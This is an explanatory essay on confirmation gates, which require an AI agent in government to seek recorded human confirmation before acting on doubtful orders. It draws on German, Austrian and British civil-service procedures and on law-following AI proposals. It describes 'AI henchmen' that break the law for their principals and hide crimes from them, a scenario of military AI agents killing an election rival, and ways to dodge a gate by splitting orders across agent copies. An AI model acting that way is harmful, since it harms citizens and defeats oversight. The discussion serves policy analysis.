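# Requiring written or higher-level confirmation before AI carries out doubtful official orders

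## What a confirmation gate is and which orders it concerns

A confirmation gate is a rule that an AI must not carry out a doubtful order until a specified human, called the confirmer, confirms it on the record. Governments have begun to use AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, such as searching records or sending letters. Sooner or later, an official will give one of them an instruction that may be illegal, and the gate is meant to deal with such cases.

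A confirmation gate is a middle course between two simpler rules. Under one, the agent carries out every order at once, as ordinary software does. Under the other, it refuses any order it judges to be illegal, as law-following AI is designed to do even when the order comes from its principal (the person or body it works for). With a gate, the agent stops, states its doubt and waits, and it does the work if the confirmer upholds the order. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) lists similar requirements for machines that decline commands. Such a machine must be able to execute commands and reason about which ones to reject, and there must be a chain of command through which the user can override its objection. The override is necessary because an objection that the user cannot override is simply a refusal.

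Civil services have long applied similar rules to people. A remonstration is a civil servant's formal objection to the legality of an order, raised with superiors before carrying it out. Supporters of such rules expect that an official who has to sign a dubious instruction will often drop it. Critics expect laundering, the use of a signature or legal opinion to make an unlawful order look lawful or to shield those who carry it out. The case for confirmation gates depends largely on which happens more often.

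### AI agents in government in late 2026

In the United States, Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that adoption had sped up in recent years, though a handful of large agencies account for most of it. The Pentagon's generative AI platform, GenAI.mil, had almost 1.7 million users by July, according to Kelley's *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026). In April, DefenseScoop (2026) quoted Glassman, a Pentagon official, as saying that users had already built 100,000 agents with the technology after two weeks.

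Army Cyber Command, for example, set up a task force in April 2026 to build AI agents for jobs such as network analysis. Lawrence (2026) reports in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* that the agents first practised in a sandbox, a closed test environment, and then moved into the Army's own part of the Defense Department network. A human operator checks each agent's work and retrains it before the operator and agent move on to the next task. The commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said the command treats each agent like a human operator with basic permissions and widens those permissions as the agent learns.

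On the civilian side, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, had 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. The IRS is now piloting an agent for possible fraud cases. The agent reads the taxpayer's reply, summarises it, builds a case and hands the file to an employee when it is ready for a decision, according to FedScoop's *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* (2026). The agency has reasons to want more such tools. It cut more than a quarter of its workforce last year, and its head now talks of an "AI-first IRS" (Heckman, 2026, *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*).

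A confirmation gate has the agent check a person's order, whereas in both examples a person checks the agent's work. The gate matters most for agents that can start official action themselves, which the IRS pilot does not do.

### Lawful, doubtful and manifestly unlawful orders

Suppose a tax agency has an AI agent that can open audits. The agency's deputy head tells it to audit the charities on an attached list and gives no reason.

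Most orders such an agent receives are plainly lawful. If the deputy head had asked for audits of every charity that filed its return a year late, the agent should have carried out the order right away, because a gate would only have wasted time.

At the other end is the manifestly unlawful order, whose illegality is plain to any reasonable person who receives it. The standard American example is the case of Lieutenant William Calley, whom a court martial convicted of murdering Vietnamese villagers at My Lai. *Why the “Orders Project” is troubling* (2020) recounts that the appeal court held that even the most ignorant man in the Army would have had to know he could not kill those people. The tax agency's equivalent would be an order to invent debts and seize the charities' money. A gate is the wrong tool for such an order because it would let the order go ahead once someone signed it. The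 Orders Project, an American group that advises service members, says in *Responding to Potentially Unlawful Orders* (2025) that troops have a duty to disobey a manifestly unlawful order to commit a clearly criminal act, or an order they actually know to be illegal.

The audit order as the deputy head gave it falls between these two groups. It is a doubtful order, an official instruction whose legality informed people could reasonably dispute. Tax agencies routinely audit charities, and a deputy head normally has the power to ask for an audit. The list might come from a data match or a confidential tip, or it might be a list of the government's critics. Whether the order is lawful depends on the reason behind it, which the agent has not been given. Refusing may block a proper investigation, while obeying may help to punish people for their politics. The gate is meant for doubtful orders because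 asking does little harm by comparison and the answer may supply the missing fact.

The worry about audits is plausible. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of AI agents at the IRS that pick political opponents for audit and leave no record of a conscious decision to support a constitutional challenge. The paper argues for law-following AI but lists how to handle legal uncertainty as an open question. A gate is one possible answer. Doubtful orders also tend to arrive together. According to the Orders Project's sourcebook, they are especially likely during political transitions, when the senior people who give orders, their lawyers and their priorities may all change at once.

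Some orders fall between the doubtful and the manifestly unlawful, such as one that is clearly illegal to a tax lawyer but not to an ordinary reader. Such an order is not doubtful in the strict sense, because informed people would agree that it is illegal, but it is not manifestly unlawful either. A human clerk would probably be unsure whether it was legal, while an AI agent that knows the tax code well might have no doubt. Supporters of gates and supporters of law-following AI disagree about whether the agent should then ask for confirmation or refuse.

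Austria uses a different test, based on which kind of law the order breaks rather than how obvious the breach is. Section 44 of its civil-service statute, reproduced in JUSLINE's *§ 44 BDG 1979 Dienstpflichten gegenüber Vorgesetzten*, lets an official refuse an order that would break the criminal law or that comes from someone without the competence to give it. If the order is illegal in any other way, the official must object first. The courts conclude that the official must in principle obey such an order once the superior has confirmed it, as a ruling on JUSLINE explains. A gate copied from Austria would therefore let through some illegal orders.

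### Four forms of gate

The mildest form requires the person who gave the order to repeat it in writing. Under section 44, the Austrian official must state the objection before obeying, unless imminent danger makes the measure too urgent to delay. The superior must then issue the order in writing, or it counts as withdrawn. Austria's Administrative Court requires the official to say what the legal doubts are and how they might be supported, though the doubts need not prove correct, according to JUSLINE's *RS Vwgh 1991/2/21 90/09/0064* (1991). In a later ruling on JUSLINE, the court accepts any written reply which shows that the superior does not share the doubts and upholds the order. Britain has a similar procedure for public spending called the ministerial direction, in which a minister gives a written instruction to proceed with spending to which the department's senior official has formally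 objected.

Under a confirmation gate, whoever receives the order waits for an answer before acting, so asking for an order in writing does not by itself make a gate. The Orders Project tells American troops to ask for written orders, but also not to delay compliance while they wait for clarification. A soldier who follows this advice may get the order in writing, but only after carrying it out.

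In a second form, the official refers the question to a higher superior. The research service of the Bundestag, the German parliament, describes a two-step version for German federal civil servants. The official first objects to the immediate superior. If that superior maintains the order and the official still has doubts, the official must turn to the next superior up. If that superior confirms the order, the official must carry it out.

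Named sign-off is a legal requirement that a specified official personally approve an act, so the person who gave the order cannot look for someone else who is willing to sign. An older version, found in constitutions, is the countersignature, where a minister signs a head of state's act and by doing so takes responsibility for it.

The last form is approval by a second person, usually called a two-person rule. It requires two authorised people for an act, so that neither can do it alone. The second person does not have to outrank the first and may work in another division or outside the agency. This form therefore differs from approval by a superior, who could have given the order alone.

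The four forms would require the following for the audit of the charities. The chief counsel and the senior auditor are only examples of people a rule might name.

| Form of gate | Confirmer | What the agent waits for | Can the deputy head pass it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order repeated in writing | The deputy head | A written reply to its objection that upholds the order | Yes |
| Approval by the next superior | The head of the agency | The head's confirmation, given with the objection in view | No |
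| Named sign-off | The official the law names, here the chief counsel | The chief counsel's own signature; a delegate's will not do | Only if the law names the deputy head |
| Second person's approval | A senior auditor from another division | Approval from the deputy head and the auditor | No, and neither can the head of the agency |

None of the four currently requires anyone to explain where the list came from. Under the Austrian model, the deputy head could write back "I have read your concerns and the order stands", and the agent would have to start the audits. A legislature could add a duty to give reasons, which would make the gate more demanding and let a later court or auditor test those reasons.

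### How a gate differs from a permission prompt

Commercial AI agents also stop to ask people for confirmation. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan describe OpenAI's demonstration of its Operator agent, which put together a grocery order but left the user to log in and confirm the payment details, because such systems were not yet reliable enough to do everything. *Think Before You Act* (2026), a paper on governing business agents, gives a more elaborate example, in which a procurement agent prepares to submit a $45,000 order to a verified supplier. The order is irreversible and exceeds a $10,000 limit, so the agent suspends it, sends a structured message to the supply chain manager and logs the exchange. The manager approves and the purchase goes ahead.

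A confirmation gate would need much the same machinery, but it would have a different trigger. The company is clearly entitled to buy from a verified supplier. The agent asks because a mistake would be expensive, and the manager decides whether the company wants the goods. With the charities, the question is whether the state may open these audits at all, and whoever confirms the order takes responsibility for using power over other people. A spending limit would not catch this case, because opening an audit costs the agency little. The agency can also close the file the next day, so an agent with only the procurement rules might never ask for confirmation.

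### What changes when the subordinate is an AI

A human subordinate who receives a doubtful order can be punished for obeying it if it is unlawful, or for disobeying it if it is lawful. Dehn, who advises soldiers, says in 6abc's *Can military members refuse orders?* that the person who disobeys bears the risk that the order was lawful, which is one reason soldiers are advised to seek clarification. Human subordinates therefore ask partly to protect themselves.

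An AI agent has no such motive because, as O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan point out, it has no innate fear of punishment. They warn of "AI henchmen", agents trained for loyalty alone that would break the law whenever doing so helped their principal. An agent that faces no legal penalty can still do harm. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, observes that an agent acting in the world will in practice either comply with the law or violate it, whatever its legal status. The agent will hesitate over the list of charities only if its developers or the agency have built it to do so. It does have the advantage that nobody can pressure it by threatening its pension.

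Unlike a German official, an AI also gains nothing from being excused. German officials bear full personal responsibility for the legality of their actions, and remonstration limits that liability. With an AI, a confirmation gate can only help by influencing the person asked to confirm or by leaving a record for later investigators.

The record may be very important. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that the responsible person, the authority and the act must remain traceable after an agent has finished, and cites Australia's Robodebt scheme as a warning. Robodebt automatically averaged welfare recipients' incomes to raise debts against them, a method that a Royal Commission found unlawful. Researchers cited in the paper blame the lack of an auditable layer between the policy and its execution, and the lack of a channel for escalating doubtful cases.

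A department that wanted to audit a thousand charities once needed many auditors, any of whom might have balked. A thousand copies of one AI model are likely to share the same blind spots, so if one copy misses a problem with the order, the rest probably will too. If they all notice it, the confirmer may face a thousand separate queries. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used the AI model Claude, through the targeting platform Maven, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. If a gate had stopped one in ten of those, somebody would have had to resolve a legal doubt roughly every 15 minutes.

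The deputy head could also avoid the confirmation gate by sending each charity's name to a different copy of the agent instead of sending the whole list to one. Each copy would receive a routine request to audit a single charity and would have no reason to ask for confirmation.

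## The case for asking in writing and then obeying

Suppose the deputy head sends the whole list of charities to one agent, the agent asks about it, and the head of the agency confirms the order in writing. In several countries, a human official would then have to open the audits, even if the official still thought them illegal. The argument for giving an AI the same rule starts from the idea that an elected government, not its staff, settles legal questions on which informed people disagree. The subordinate owes the government a warning before acting. If the government goes ahead anyway, the warning and the reply stay on file so that courts and parliaments can later judge who was right.

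### Who decides a contested legal question

Governments often have to act before any court has ruled. When a minister first uses a new power, there is no judgment to consult, and waiting for one would mean never using the power.

In September 2026 three senior British ministers sent all their colleagues a letter, the UK Government's *The Simplification and Agency of Government* (2026). They wrote that the law is often "not black and white", so ministers should decide how to proceed whenever there is a tenable legal argument for doing so. They argued on democratic grounds that advice should inform such choices, but that the choices belong to "those elected and empowered to choose".

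The Attorney General's Office issued its *Attorney General's Legal Guidance* (2026) the same week, turning this into instructions for government lawyers. A legal argument is tenable if a lawyer for the government could properly put it to a court under the profession's rules. If there is no such argument, the lawyer must advise that the action is unlawful. Otherwise, the lawyer must make clear that the minister can properly take the decision, and must also give the government's chance of losing in court, which the guidance sorts into four bands. Even in the highest band, above 70%, the guidance labels the decision "proper and constitutional".

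Under this standard, an AI that refused every order it judged more likely illegal than legal would refuse many orders that a British minister may properly give. It would overrule the minister on everything in the top two bands, which start at 50%.

An AI that refuses orders it considers unlawful would impose its reading of the law on a larger scale than any human official could. When one clerk refuses an order, the manager can ask another, who may read the law differently. Copies of one model would probably all read it the same way, so their reading would bind the agency almost as firmly as a court's. People who favour obeying after confirmation can accept that the model may interpret the law better than the government does, because their argument is that voters can remove a government that gets the law wrong but can't remove a model.

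Jones (2026), in *New government, new legal risk guidance*, sees a danger in the British version. Jones ran the government's legal department when it wrote the first edition of the guidance in 2015, and he agrees that ministers should take the final decision. But the new edition also tells lawyers that a low risk of anyone suing is an important factor for the minister. Together, these points suggest that a minister could properly go ahead with something 90% likely to be unlawful because no court would ever review it. Jones notes that many government decisions never reach court, since ordinary people often cannot afford to bring a case.

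This is a serious problem for the democratic argument, which lets the government decide now provided someone else can judge later. A charity that receives an audit letter will rarely find out how it got onto the list. Without some way for the record to reach an outsider, the government would be the judge of its own powers.

Jones also describes how much the guidance has changed between governments. Suella Braverman's version avoided saying that an action should stop if there was no respectable argument for it. Lord Hermer's treated reliance on a tenable argument as a last resort, and the present version has moved part of the way back. An AI agent tied to the current guidance would change its behaviour with each new Attorney General, unless Parliament set the standard in statute.

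### German remonstration, step by step

Germany has put the whole procedure into section 63 of its Federal Civil Servants Act, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Bundesbeamtengesetz* (2009). The section deals with a conflict between two other duties. Officials must carry out their superiors' orders, but they also bear full personal responsibility for the legality of what they do. An official who receives an illegal order seems bound to break one duty or the other. The way out is as follows:

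1. The official objects to the immediate superior without delay.
2. If the order stands and the doubts remain, the official must go to the next superior up.
3. If the next superior confirms the order, the official must carry it out, and the law releases the official from personal responsibility.
4. The superior must put the confirmation in writing if the official asks for it.

Written confirmation is optional in Germany, whereas in Austria an order lapses if the superior does not put it in writing after an objection. German officials must, however, take their objection up a level. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the parliament's research service, stresses that responsibility moves to the confirming superior only after the official has objected at both levels, so an official who objects once and then obeys is still responsible for the act.

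Under the same Act, officials who breach their duties deliberately or through gross negligence must compensate the state for the damage, and any culpable breach is a disciplinary offence.

The official must not carry out an order that violates human dignity, whoever confirms it. The same goes for an order to commit a crime or a regulatory offence (a lesser breach that carries a fine), if the official can recognise it as one. If an order is illegal in some other way, for example because the agency has exceeded its powers or skipped a required hearing, the official has to carry it out once the higher superior has confirmed it.

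If the immediate superior demands action at once because delay would be dangerous, and the higher superior cannot decide in time, the official must obey the immediate superior. The official is still released from responsibility, and the same exceptions apply. The official can ask for written confirmation right after carrying out the order.

In the tax agency, the agent would first tell the deputy head that it has been given no reason for the list and that auditing charities for their politics would be illegal. If the deputy head upheld the order without removing the doubt, the agent would take the same concerns to the head of the agency. If the head confirmed the order, the agent would begin the audits. The agent should always ask for confirmation in writing. A human official might not ask, for fear of seeming to distrust the boss, but an agent can do so routinely.

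The emergency route would need to be stricter for an AI. While the head of the agency is on a long flight, the deputy head might claim that the charities are about to move their money abroad. A human auditor told to start at once might open two or three files before the plane lands. The agent could open all of them in minutes, on the word of the one person whose motives are in doubt.

The exception for offences would also work differently for an AI, because it depends on what the official can recognise. A clerk who has never read the law on regulatory offences may carry out a confirmed order in good faith, but a model that knows that law thoroughly would recognise the offence and have to refuse. If the German rule were copied word for word, a capable AI would therefore refuse more often than the people it replaced. It would act much like a law-following AI when ordered to commit crimes or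 regulatory offences, but it would still obey confirmed orders that were illegal in other ways.

### Portugal, China and India

Portugal has a shorter version in Article 271 of its constitution. Officials who follow a legitimate superior's order on a service matter are not liable if they first objected to the order or demanded it in writing. They do not have to take the matter to a higher superior. The duty to obey ends when obeying would be a crime.

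Under Article 60 of China's Civil Servant Law, an official who thinks an order is wrong may propose that the superior correct or withdraw it. If the superior refuses, or demands immediate action, the official must comply and the superior bears the consequences. But officials who carry out a plainly illegal order remain responsible for their part. The article does not require anything in writing, so a later investigator may have no record of the exchange. It also does not rest on elections, which suggests that the democratic argument is only one reason for such rules and that states adopt them partly to keep the chain of command working.

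Under the conduct rules for India's senior administrative services, a superior's directions should ordinarily be in writing. If an oral direction is unavoidable, the superior must confirm it in writing immediately afterwards, and the official who received it must ask for that confirmation. In *T.S.R. Subramanian v Union of India* (2013), a case brought by retired officials, the Supreme Court told civil servants not to act on oral instructions and ordered governments to enforce the practice of recording them. The court was worried about improper pressure that leaves no trace. But the rule covers only the form of the order. It does not require the official to raise a legal objection, and a superior can easily put an unlawful order in writing.

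### British ministerial directions

Britain has no general remonstration procedure like Germany's, but it has a well-developed one for spending. Each department has an accounting officer, normally its most senior official, who answers personally to Parliament for the department's use of money. Under HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money*, the accounting officer has to check significant proposals against four tests:

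- **Regularity:** the spending has a sufficient legal basis, Parliament's authority and the Treasury's approval.
- **Propriety:** it meets high standards of public conduct and respects Parliament's expectations.
- **Value for money:** it is a good use of public funds compared with the alternatives, including doing nothing.
- **Feasibility:** the department can carry it out properly and on time with the resources it has.

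If a proposal fails a test, the accounting officer first looks for a way to change it so that it passes. If there isn't one and the minister still wants to proceed, the accounting officer must ask for a formal written direction and say which test the proposal fails. The minister may give the direction orally at first, but must promptly confirm it in writing.

Once the direction arrives, the accounting officer has to follow it "without further ado", and then sends the request, the direction and other relevant papers to the Public Accounts Committee, which examines spending for the House of Commons, and to the committee that oversees the department. The accounting officer also sends copies to the Treasury and to the Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office, and then publishes the request and the direction on the government's website. If secrecy is in the public interest,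 the same people still receive the papers, along with an estimate of when publication will be possible. The Scottish Government's *Memorandum to Accountable Officers* sets up a similar system, with copies for Scotland's auditor and parliamentary audit committee.

The British record therefore leaves the department without anyone asking for it. A German remonstration goes into the file on the matter, and usually only the official's superiors know about it. According to the research service, members of the Bundestag can ask how many remonstrations there have been without affecting anyone's privacy, but a request for names has to be weighed against the officials' rights. The service sees some value in this confidentiality, because officials who expected public hostility or damage to their careers might stop objecting.

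An AI agent has no career to damage, so this reason for secrecy does not apply. A government could copy Germany's two stages and send every objection to an outside auditor, as Britain does, without deterring the agent from objecting.

Britain's publication of ministerial directions also has gaps. Freeguard (2015) found that a direction the business secretary, Vince Cable, gave in January 2015 did not appear until July. Durrant (2021), in *The increase in ministerial directions should not become a habit*, mentions others that went unpublished for many months, including one on London's proposed Garden Bridge. In February 2026 an MP asked whether ministers had issued any confidential directions since July 2024. The Chief Secretary to the Treasury, Murray (2026), replied in *Ministerial Powers* that the government does not publish such information.

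### How often ministers give directions, and why

The published numbers of ministerial directions are small. Freeguard counted 55 between 1990 and mid-2015, including 14 at the Ministry of Defence and 12 at the business department and its predecessors. There were seven in 2018, five in 2019 and 19 in 2020, according to Civil Service World's *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds* (2021). Durrant reports that the 2020 total was the highest ever, and 14 of the 19 concerned the Covid-19 pandemic. The government's collection, *Ministerial Directions*, has none for 2011 to 2014 and entries for every year from 2018 to 2026.

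The vast majority of the directions Freeguard counted followed an objection about value for money. In June 2020, for example, the government published six in which the business secretary, Alok Sharma, overrode doubts about the value of support schemes for companies. Other directions that year let departments break their spending limits. Durrant also recalls that during the 2008 financial crisis the Chancellor, Alistair Darling, directed Treasury officials to guarantee British savings in Icelandic banks. The Treasury did not consider this the best use of public money, but Durrant thinks it was the right political decision.

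Cases like these suit the democratic argument well, since a minister can decide that public confidence is worth what an official calculates a scheme will cost. They are much less informative about illegal orders, because an official who thinks a scheme is wasteful may have no doubt that it is lawful. The total of 19 directions in 2020 is therefore not a count of suspected breaches of the law, and the scarcity of directions in earlier years doesn't prove that ministers gave no unlawful orders.

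### Whether a direction can cover an illegal act

According to HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money*, a ministerial direction "does not permit unlawful action" and gives no protection if a court finds the act unlawful. It also does not make irregular spending regular. The Treasury's *Spending in a Crisis* (2026) adds that the accounting officer's judgement of the proposal stays the same after the direction, and that the accounting officer must bring the spending back into line with the four tests as soon as possible.

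Yet the regularity test includes having a sufficient legal basis, so an accounting officer who doubts that basis can ask for a direction and will then have to follow it. The two rules are compatible only if someone separates doubtful orders from unlawful ones beforehand. The Attorney General's guidance does this by testing whether there is a tenable argument that the act is lawful. If there is, the minister may decide; otherwise the act is unlawful and no direction can authorise it. If someone proposes to go ahead anyway, the lawyers must make sure that the Law Officers, the government's chief legal advisers, know.

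This works in theory, but at least one direction was for an act that a court later found unlawful. In 1988 two British companies, Balfour Beatty and GEC, applied for British aid to build a hydroelectric dam on the Pergau river in Malaysia. By law the Foreign Secretary could give aid only to promote a country's development or economy, or the welfare of its people. According to the High Court's judgment in *R v Secretary of State for Foreign Affairs* (1994), Margaret Thatcher offered Malaysia up to £68.25 million in March 1989, provided that a full economic appraisal supported the dam. Two weeks later the companies raised their estimate from £316 million to £397 million, and an economist at the Overseas Development Administration, the government's aid department, noted that the dam was now uneconomic. The department later worked out that Malaysians would pay £100 million more for electricity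 over 35 years than with cheaper alternatives.

Sir Tim Lankester, the department's senior official and accounting officer, advised against the grant on 5 February 1991. He wrote that the aid would not contribute to Malaysia's development and would at best offset the extra cost of choosing Pergau. Two days later he asked for a ministerial direction in case the government wanted to spend the money anyway. The Foreign Secretary, Douglas Hurd, approved the aid that month and gave the direction on 4 July. Britain and Malaysia signed the financial agreement four days later.

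According to Statewatch's *UK*, the public learned of Lankester's objection in October 1993 from a National Audit Office report. Two parliamentary committees held hearings early the next year. The World Development Movement, a campaign group, then asked the government to promise to make no further payments. When the Foreign Secretary refused, the group went to court.

On 10 November 1994 the court ruled that the decision to give the aid was unlawful. The judges reasoned that the law allowed aid for sound development and that this project was too uneconomic to qualify. They saw no real difference, in a case this bad, between spending money wastefully and spending it without legal power.

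Supporters of asking and then obeying can fairly claim Pergau as a success. Lankester gave his warning and then obeyed, and his objection later helped auditors, MPs and judges hold the government to account. But the ruling came more than three years after the direction and required a good deal of outside help. During the hearing the judges refused to order the government to hand over Lankester's two minutes, whose substance had already come out through other channels. They also had to decide whether a campaign group could bring the case. The delay mattered less because Britain was to pay the money over 14 years, so there were still payments to stop. An audit of a small charity might be over in a few months, and a ruling three years later would come after its donors had left.

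The case also shows that people can easily misjudge what kind of problem they have. In the UK Parliament's *Pergau dam*, a minister told MPs that Lankester had asked for the direction on the ground of prudent and economical administration, "not because of any issue of propriety". The direction would have appeared in Freeguard's statistics as a dispute about value for money. An AI agent instructed to ask only about doubtful legality might have paid the grant without asking, unless it had worked out that a project this wasteful could fall outside the aid law.

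### The audit under the British procedure

If the tax agency used British-style directions, the agent would soon report its doubt about the deputy head's order to the accounting officer, who would compare the order with the four tests. Opening the audits is cheap, so the accounting officer would focus on regularity and propriety rather than cost. The officer would probably first try to change the order, for example by replacing the list with a published rule for choosing which charities to audit. If the deputy head refused, the officer would refer the matter to the responsible minister. The audits could begin only after the minister had directed them in writing, and the auditors and committees would receive the papers.

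The British procedure fits the democratic argument better than the German one because it brings in a politician who has to answer to Parliament. In Germany, the next superior up is usually another career official, so two unelected people could settle a contested legal question between them.

Referring every query to a minister would also be slow, and few ministers would have time for all the queries a thousand agents could raise. The Treasury has faced a similar difficulty with people. A direction has to specify the spending it covers, and a minister cannot issue a general one that sets aside the four tests for all spending. But during the preparations for Brexit, the Treasury let one direction per department cover several areas of spending, as long as the request made a separate, clear case for each. A minister could handle the audits similarly, making one decision on the whole list and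 stating a reason for each charity. The deputy head would then gain nothing by splitting the list among many agents, provided that the agency's systems recombined their queries.

Confidentiality would be harder to handle, because tax agencies have good reasons not to announce whom they are auditing. The minister would probably ask to keep the direction secret. The auditors and the committees would still see it, but the charities, which are the most likely to sue, would not.

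### An AI has no liability to lose

The obvious objection to copying these procedures for AI is that the German one looks like a bargain in which the official obeys and in return escapes liability, and an AI agent has no liability to escape.

Part of this difference is harmless. An AI agent does not need the protection that the release gives to officials, and the government loses nothing by leaving it out. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages also says remonstration has a second function, making the authority check its own order against the law. That check does not depend on whether the subordinate has anything to lose, so the head of the agency has to consider the same question about the charities whether a clerk or an AI raises it.

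But liability also gives German officials a reason to speak up, since an official who doesn't raise doubts remains fully responsible. An AI agent has no such reason, and the agency may well grow annoyed by its doubts. If a supplier quietly adjusted the model to ask half as often, the work would go faster and no one would face a penalty. A legislature that wanted the German procedure for AI would therefore have to make some person, perhaps the official in charge of the system, answerable for the questions the agent fails to ask.

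Liability matters for the confirmer too. When a human subordinate is told to carry out an illegal audit, both the subordinate and the person who gave the order may be responsible before the confirmation. The procedure moves the subordinate's share to the superior who confirms. With an AI, only the deputy head who gave the order is responsible. If the deputy head repeats it in writing, the evidence improves but nobody new takes responsibility. Sending the question to the head of the agency means that someone who might never have heard of the list now has to answer for it. Going up a level is therefore the more valuable half of the German procedure for an AI, and a gate that only asked for the order again would leave it out.

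The law would also have to say plainly that confirmation releases nobody from responsibility. Otherwise the deputy head might argue that, because the agent had checked the order and the head had approved it, the two officials shared the blame with a machine, which cannot bear any.

The British system depends less on liability. A direction makes the minister accountable for the decision, but the accounting officer keeps their own opinion of it and may have to explain the minister's decision to a committee of MPs. An agent could record its reasons in a log, though MPs would still need a person to question. The simplest solution would be for the accounting officer to adopt the agent's objection as their own, but the objection would then depend again on the courage of a human official with a career to protect.

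Human officials also have options outside these procedures. One who has objected twice and been overruled can resign or ask for a transfer. German officials owe their employer confidentiality, but the Federal Civil Servants Act lets them report a well-founded suspicion of corruption to a prosecutor, and it also exempts reports made under the whistleblower law. A superior who confirms an order knows that the official may do any of these things. An AI agent that always obeys after confirmation poses no such risk to the superior, unless its objection automatically goes to someone outside the agency.

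## The case for refusing whoever signs

If the deputy head's list turns out to be a list of the government's critics, the audits are illegal whether or not the head of the agency confirms the order. Confirmation only changes who takes the blame. People who hold this view want an AI agent to refuse an illegal order no matter how many officials sign it. They also warn that a signature can do harm, because a hesitant subordinate may carry out the order once it is signed.

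### What a signature can change

Walker-Munro, writing about Australian military law, states the basic rule that an unlawful act does not become lawful merely because a superior officer orders it. The same goes for orders from the top. Ghiotto (2025) argues that even if a US president has immunity for ordering a rival's assassination, the order is still unlawful and the military must disobey it.

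Private employees are in a similar position. *Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, draws on the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of someone else, called the principal. Agents only have to obey lawful instructions, and they remain personally liable for unlawful acts they commit on the principal's orders. The principal cannot authorise an agent to do something the principal has no right to do.

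Sometimes, though, a signature does settle the legal question. If the law let only the chief counsel order audits of charities, the deputy head's order would be unlawful until the chief counsel signed it. A confirmation can also bring new information, for example that the list came from a routine data match. The objection therefore applies when the doubt is about the order's purpose or content and the confirming official replies only that the order stands, which gives the agent no new reason to think the audits legal.

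### Nuremberg and the postwar German army

The best-known statement of this view comes from the trials of Nazi leaders at Nuremberg. In 1950 the United Nations' International Law Commission summarised the law the tribunal had applied. Its Principle IV holds that acting on the order of a government or superior does not relieve a person of responsibility under international law, "provided a moral choice was in fact possible to him". The tribunal's charter let judges treat an order as a reason for a lighter sentence, but not as a defence. The principle covers orders from governments as well as from officers, so confirmation from higher up the chain of command would not have helped the defendants.

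West Germany wrote similar limits into its Soldiers Act of 1956. A soldier must normally carry out orders fully and at once, but may ignore an order that serves no official purpose or violates the soldier's own dignity. A soldier must not obey an order to commit a crime, even if a higher officer confirms it. Anyone who obeys such an order is guilty if they recognised the crime or if it was obvious in the circumstances. Unlike German civil servants, soldiers must obey an order to commit a regulatory offence.

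These rules strongly support refusing a manifestly unlawful order, but give much weaker support for refusing a doubtful one, because a German soldier has no duty to investigate whether an order is lawful in every respect. American practice is similar. Under the Army doctrine quoted by Lawfare, soldiers must disobey unlawful orders, but should seek legal counsel if the question is complex and use their own best judgement if there is no time.

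Some reformers want a firmer duty to refuse. Opinio Juris' *Reforming Military Obedience* (2026) calls for a right, enforceable in court, to refuse orders that break the legal limits on the use of force. Dan Maurer, a law professor whose proposals appear in *What's a lawful order?* (2026), would impose an affirmative duty to disobey unlawful orders and a second duty to seek confirmation when an order's legality is in doubt.

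### Law-following AI

O'Keefe and colleagues apply the same idea to AI. The AI henchmen they warn against would still obey many laws, but only to keep their principals out of trouble, just as a careful drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit. A henchman might hide its crimes from its principal, who could then plausibly deny knowing about them. A law-following AI would obey the law even when breaking it carried no risk for its principal.

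The paper's main concern is governments. An elected leader who wants to become a dictator needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. Replacing them with AI henchmen would remove this obstacle. In one of the paper's scenarios, a president losing a re-election race secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill her opponent, and they hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. Requiring the president to confirm the order would not have stopped her, because she had already decided to have him killed.

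In their shorter article, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan argue that government employees should refuse illegal orders "in the first instance" rather than merely accept responsibility afterwards. They note that the preferred remedy for a constitutional violation is an injunction, a court order to stop, and they object to the idea that officials may break the law if they accept the penalty. A confirmation gate is open to this objection because an agency head who is willing to risk a scandal can sign, and the audits go ahead.

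The longer paper's prison example shows both the appeal and the limits of requiring confirmation. A warden forges a note from the prison doctor telling the pharmacist to withhold a prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner could sue a human warden for damages, but if an AI ran the prison and did the same thing, there might be nobody to sue. Requiring a human to approve such instructions would give the prisoner someone to sue. It would not save the prisoner's sight, though, and the pharmacist acted on a document that looked proper.

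O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress fund government AI agents only if they follow the law. An agency would have to show this in a specified test before using an agent. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan care most about the government's coercive powers, such as surveillance, prosecution and imprisonment, and would probably not require the same of an agent that designs leaflets for national parks.

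### What a law-following AI would do with a doubtful order

The proposal is less strict about doubtful orders than its name suggests. O'Keefe and colleagues are open to an agent sometimes taking actions it thinks may be illegal. They want it to follow the core of constitutional and criminal law rigorously, but do not insist that it obey every law perfectly. In an interview with Lawfare, O'Keefe said it would be bad to make the project depend on knowing in advance how every law applies to every situation.

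An agent might decide what the law requires in two ways. It could rely on its own reading, but that reading might be wildly unorthodox, and acting on it could unsettle the legal order. Alternatively, it could predict how a court would rule, though it would have to leave out illegitimate influences, such as the chance of bribing a judge, hiding evidence or obtaining a pardon. This second method is difficult because many rules binding the executive, perhaps including those on choosing whom to audit, are unlikely ever to come before a court.

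The paper also says that a law-following AI should probably consult human lawyers in some situations, though doing so for every legal question would make it much less efficient. This is similar to a confirmation gate, except that the agent still has to decide whether the order is lawful after consulting a lawyer, whereas under a gate it acts once the confirmer has signed.

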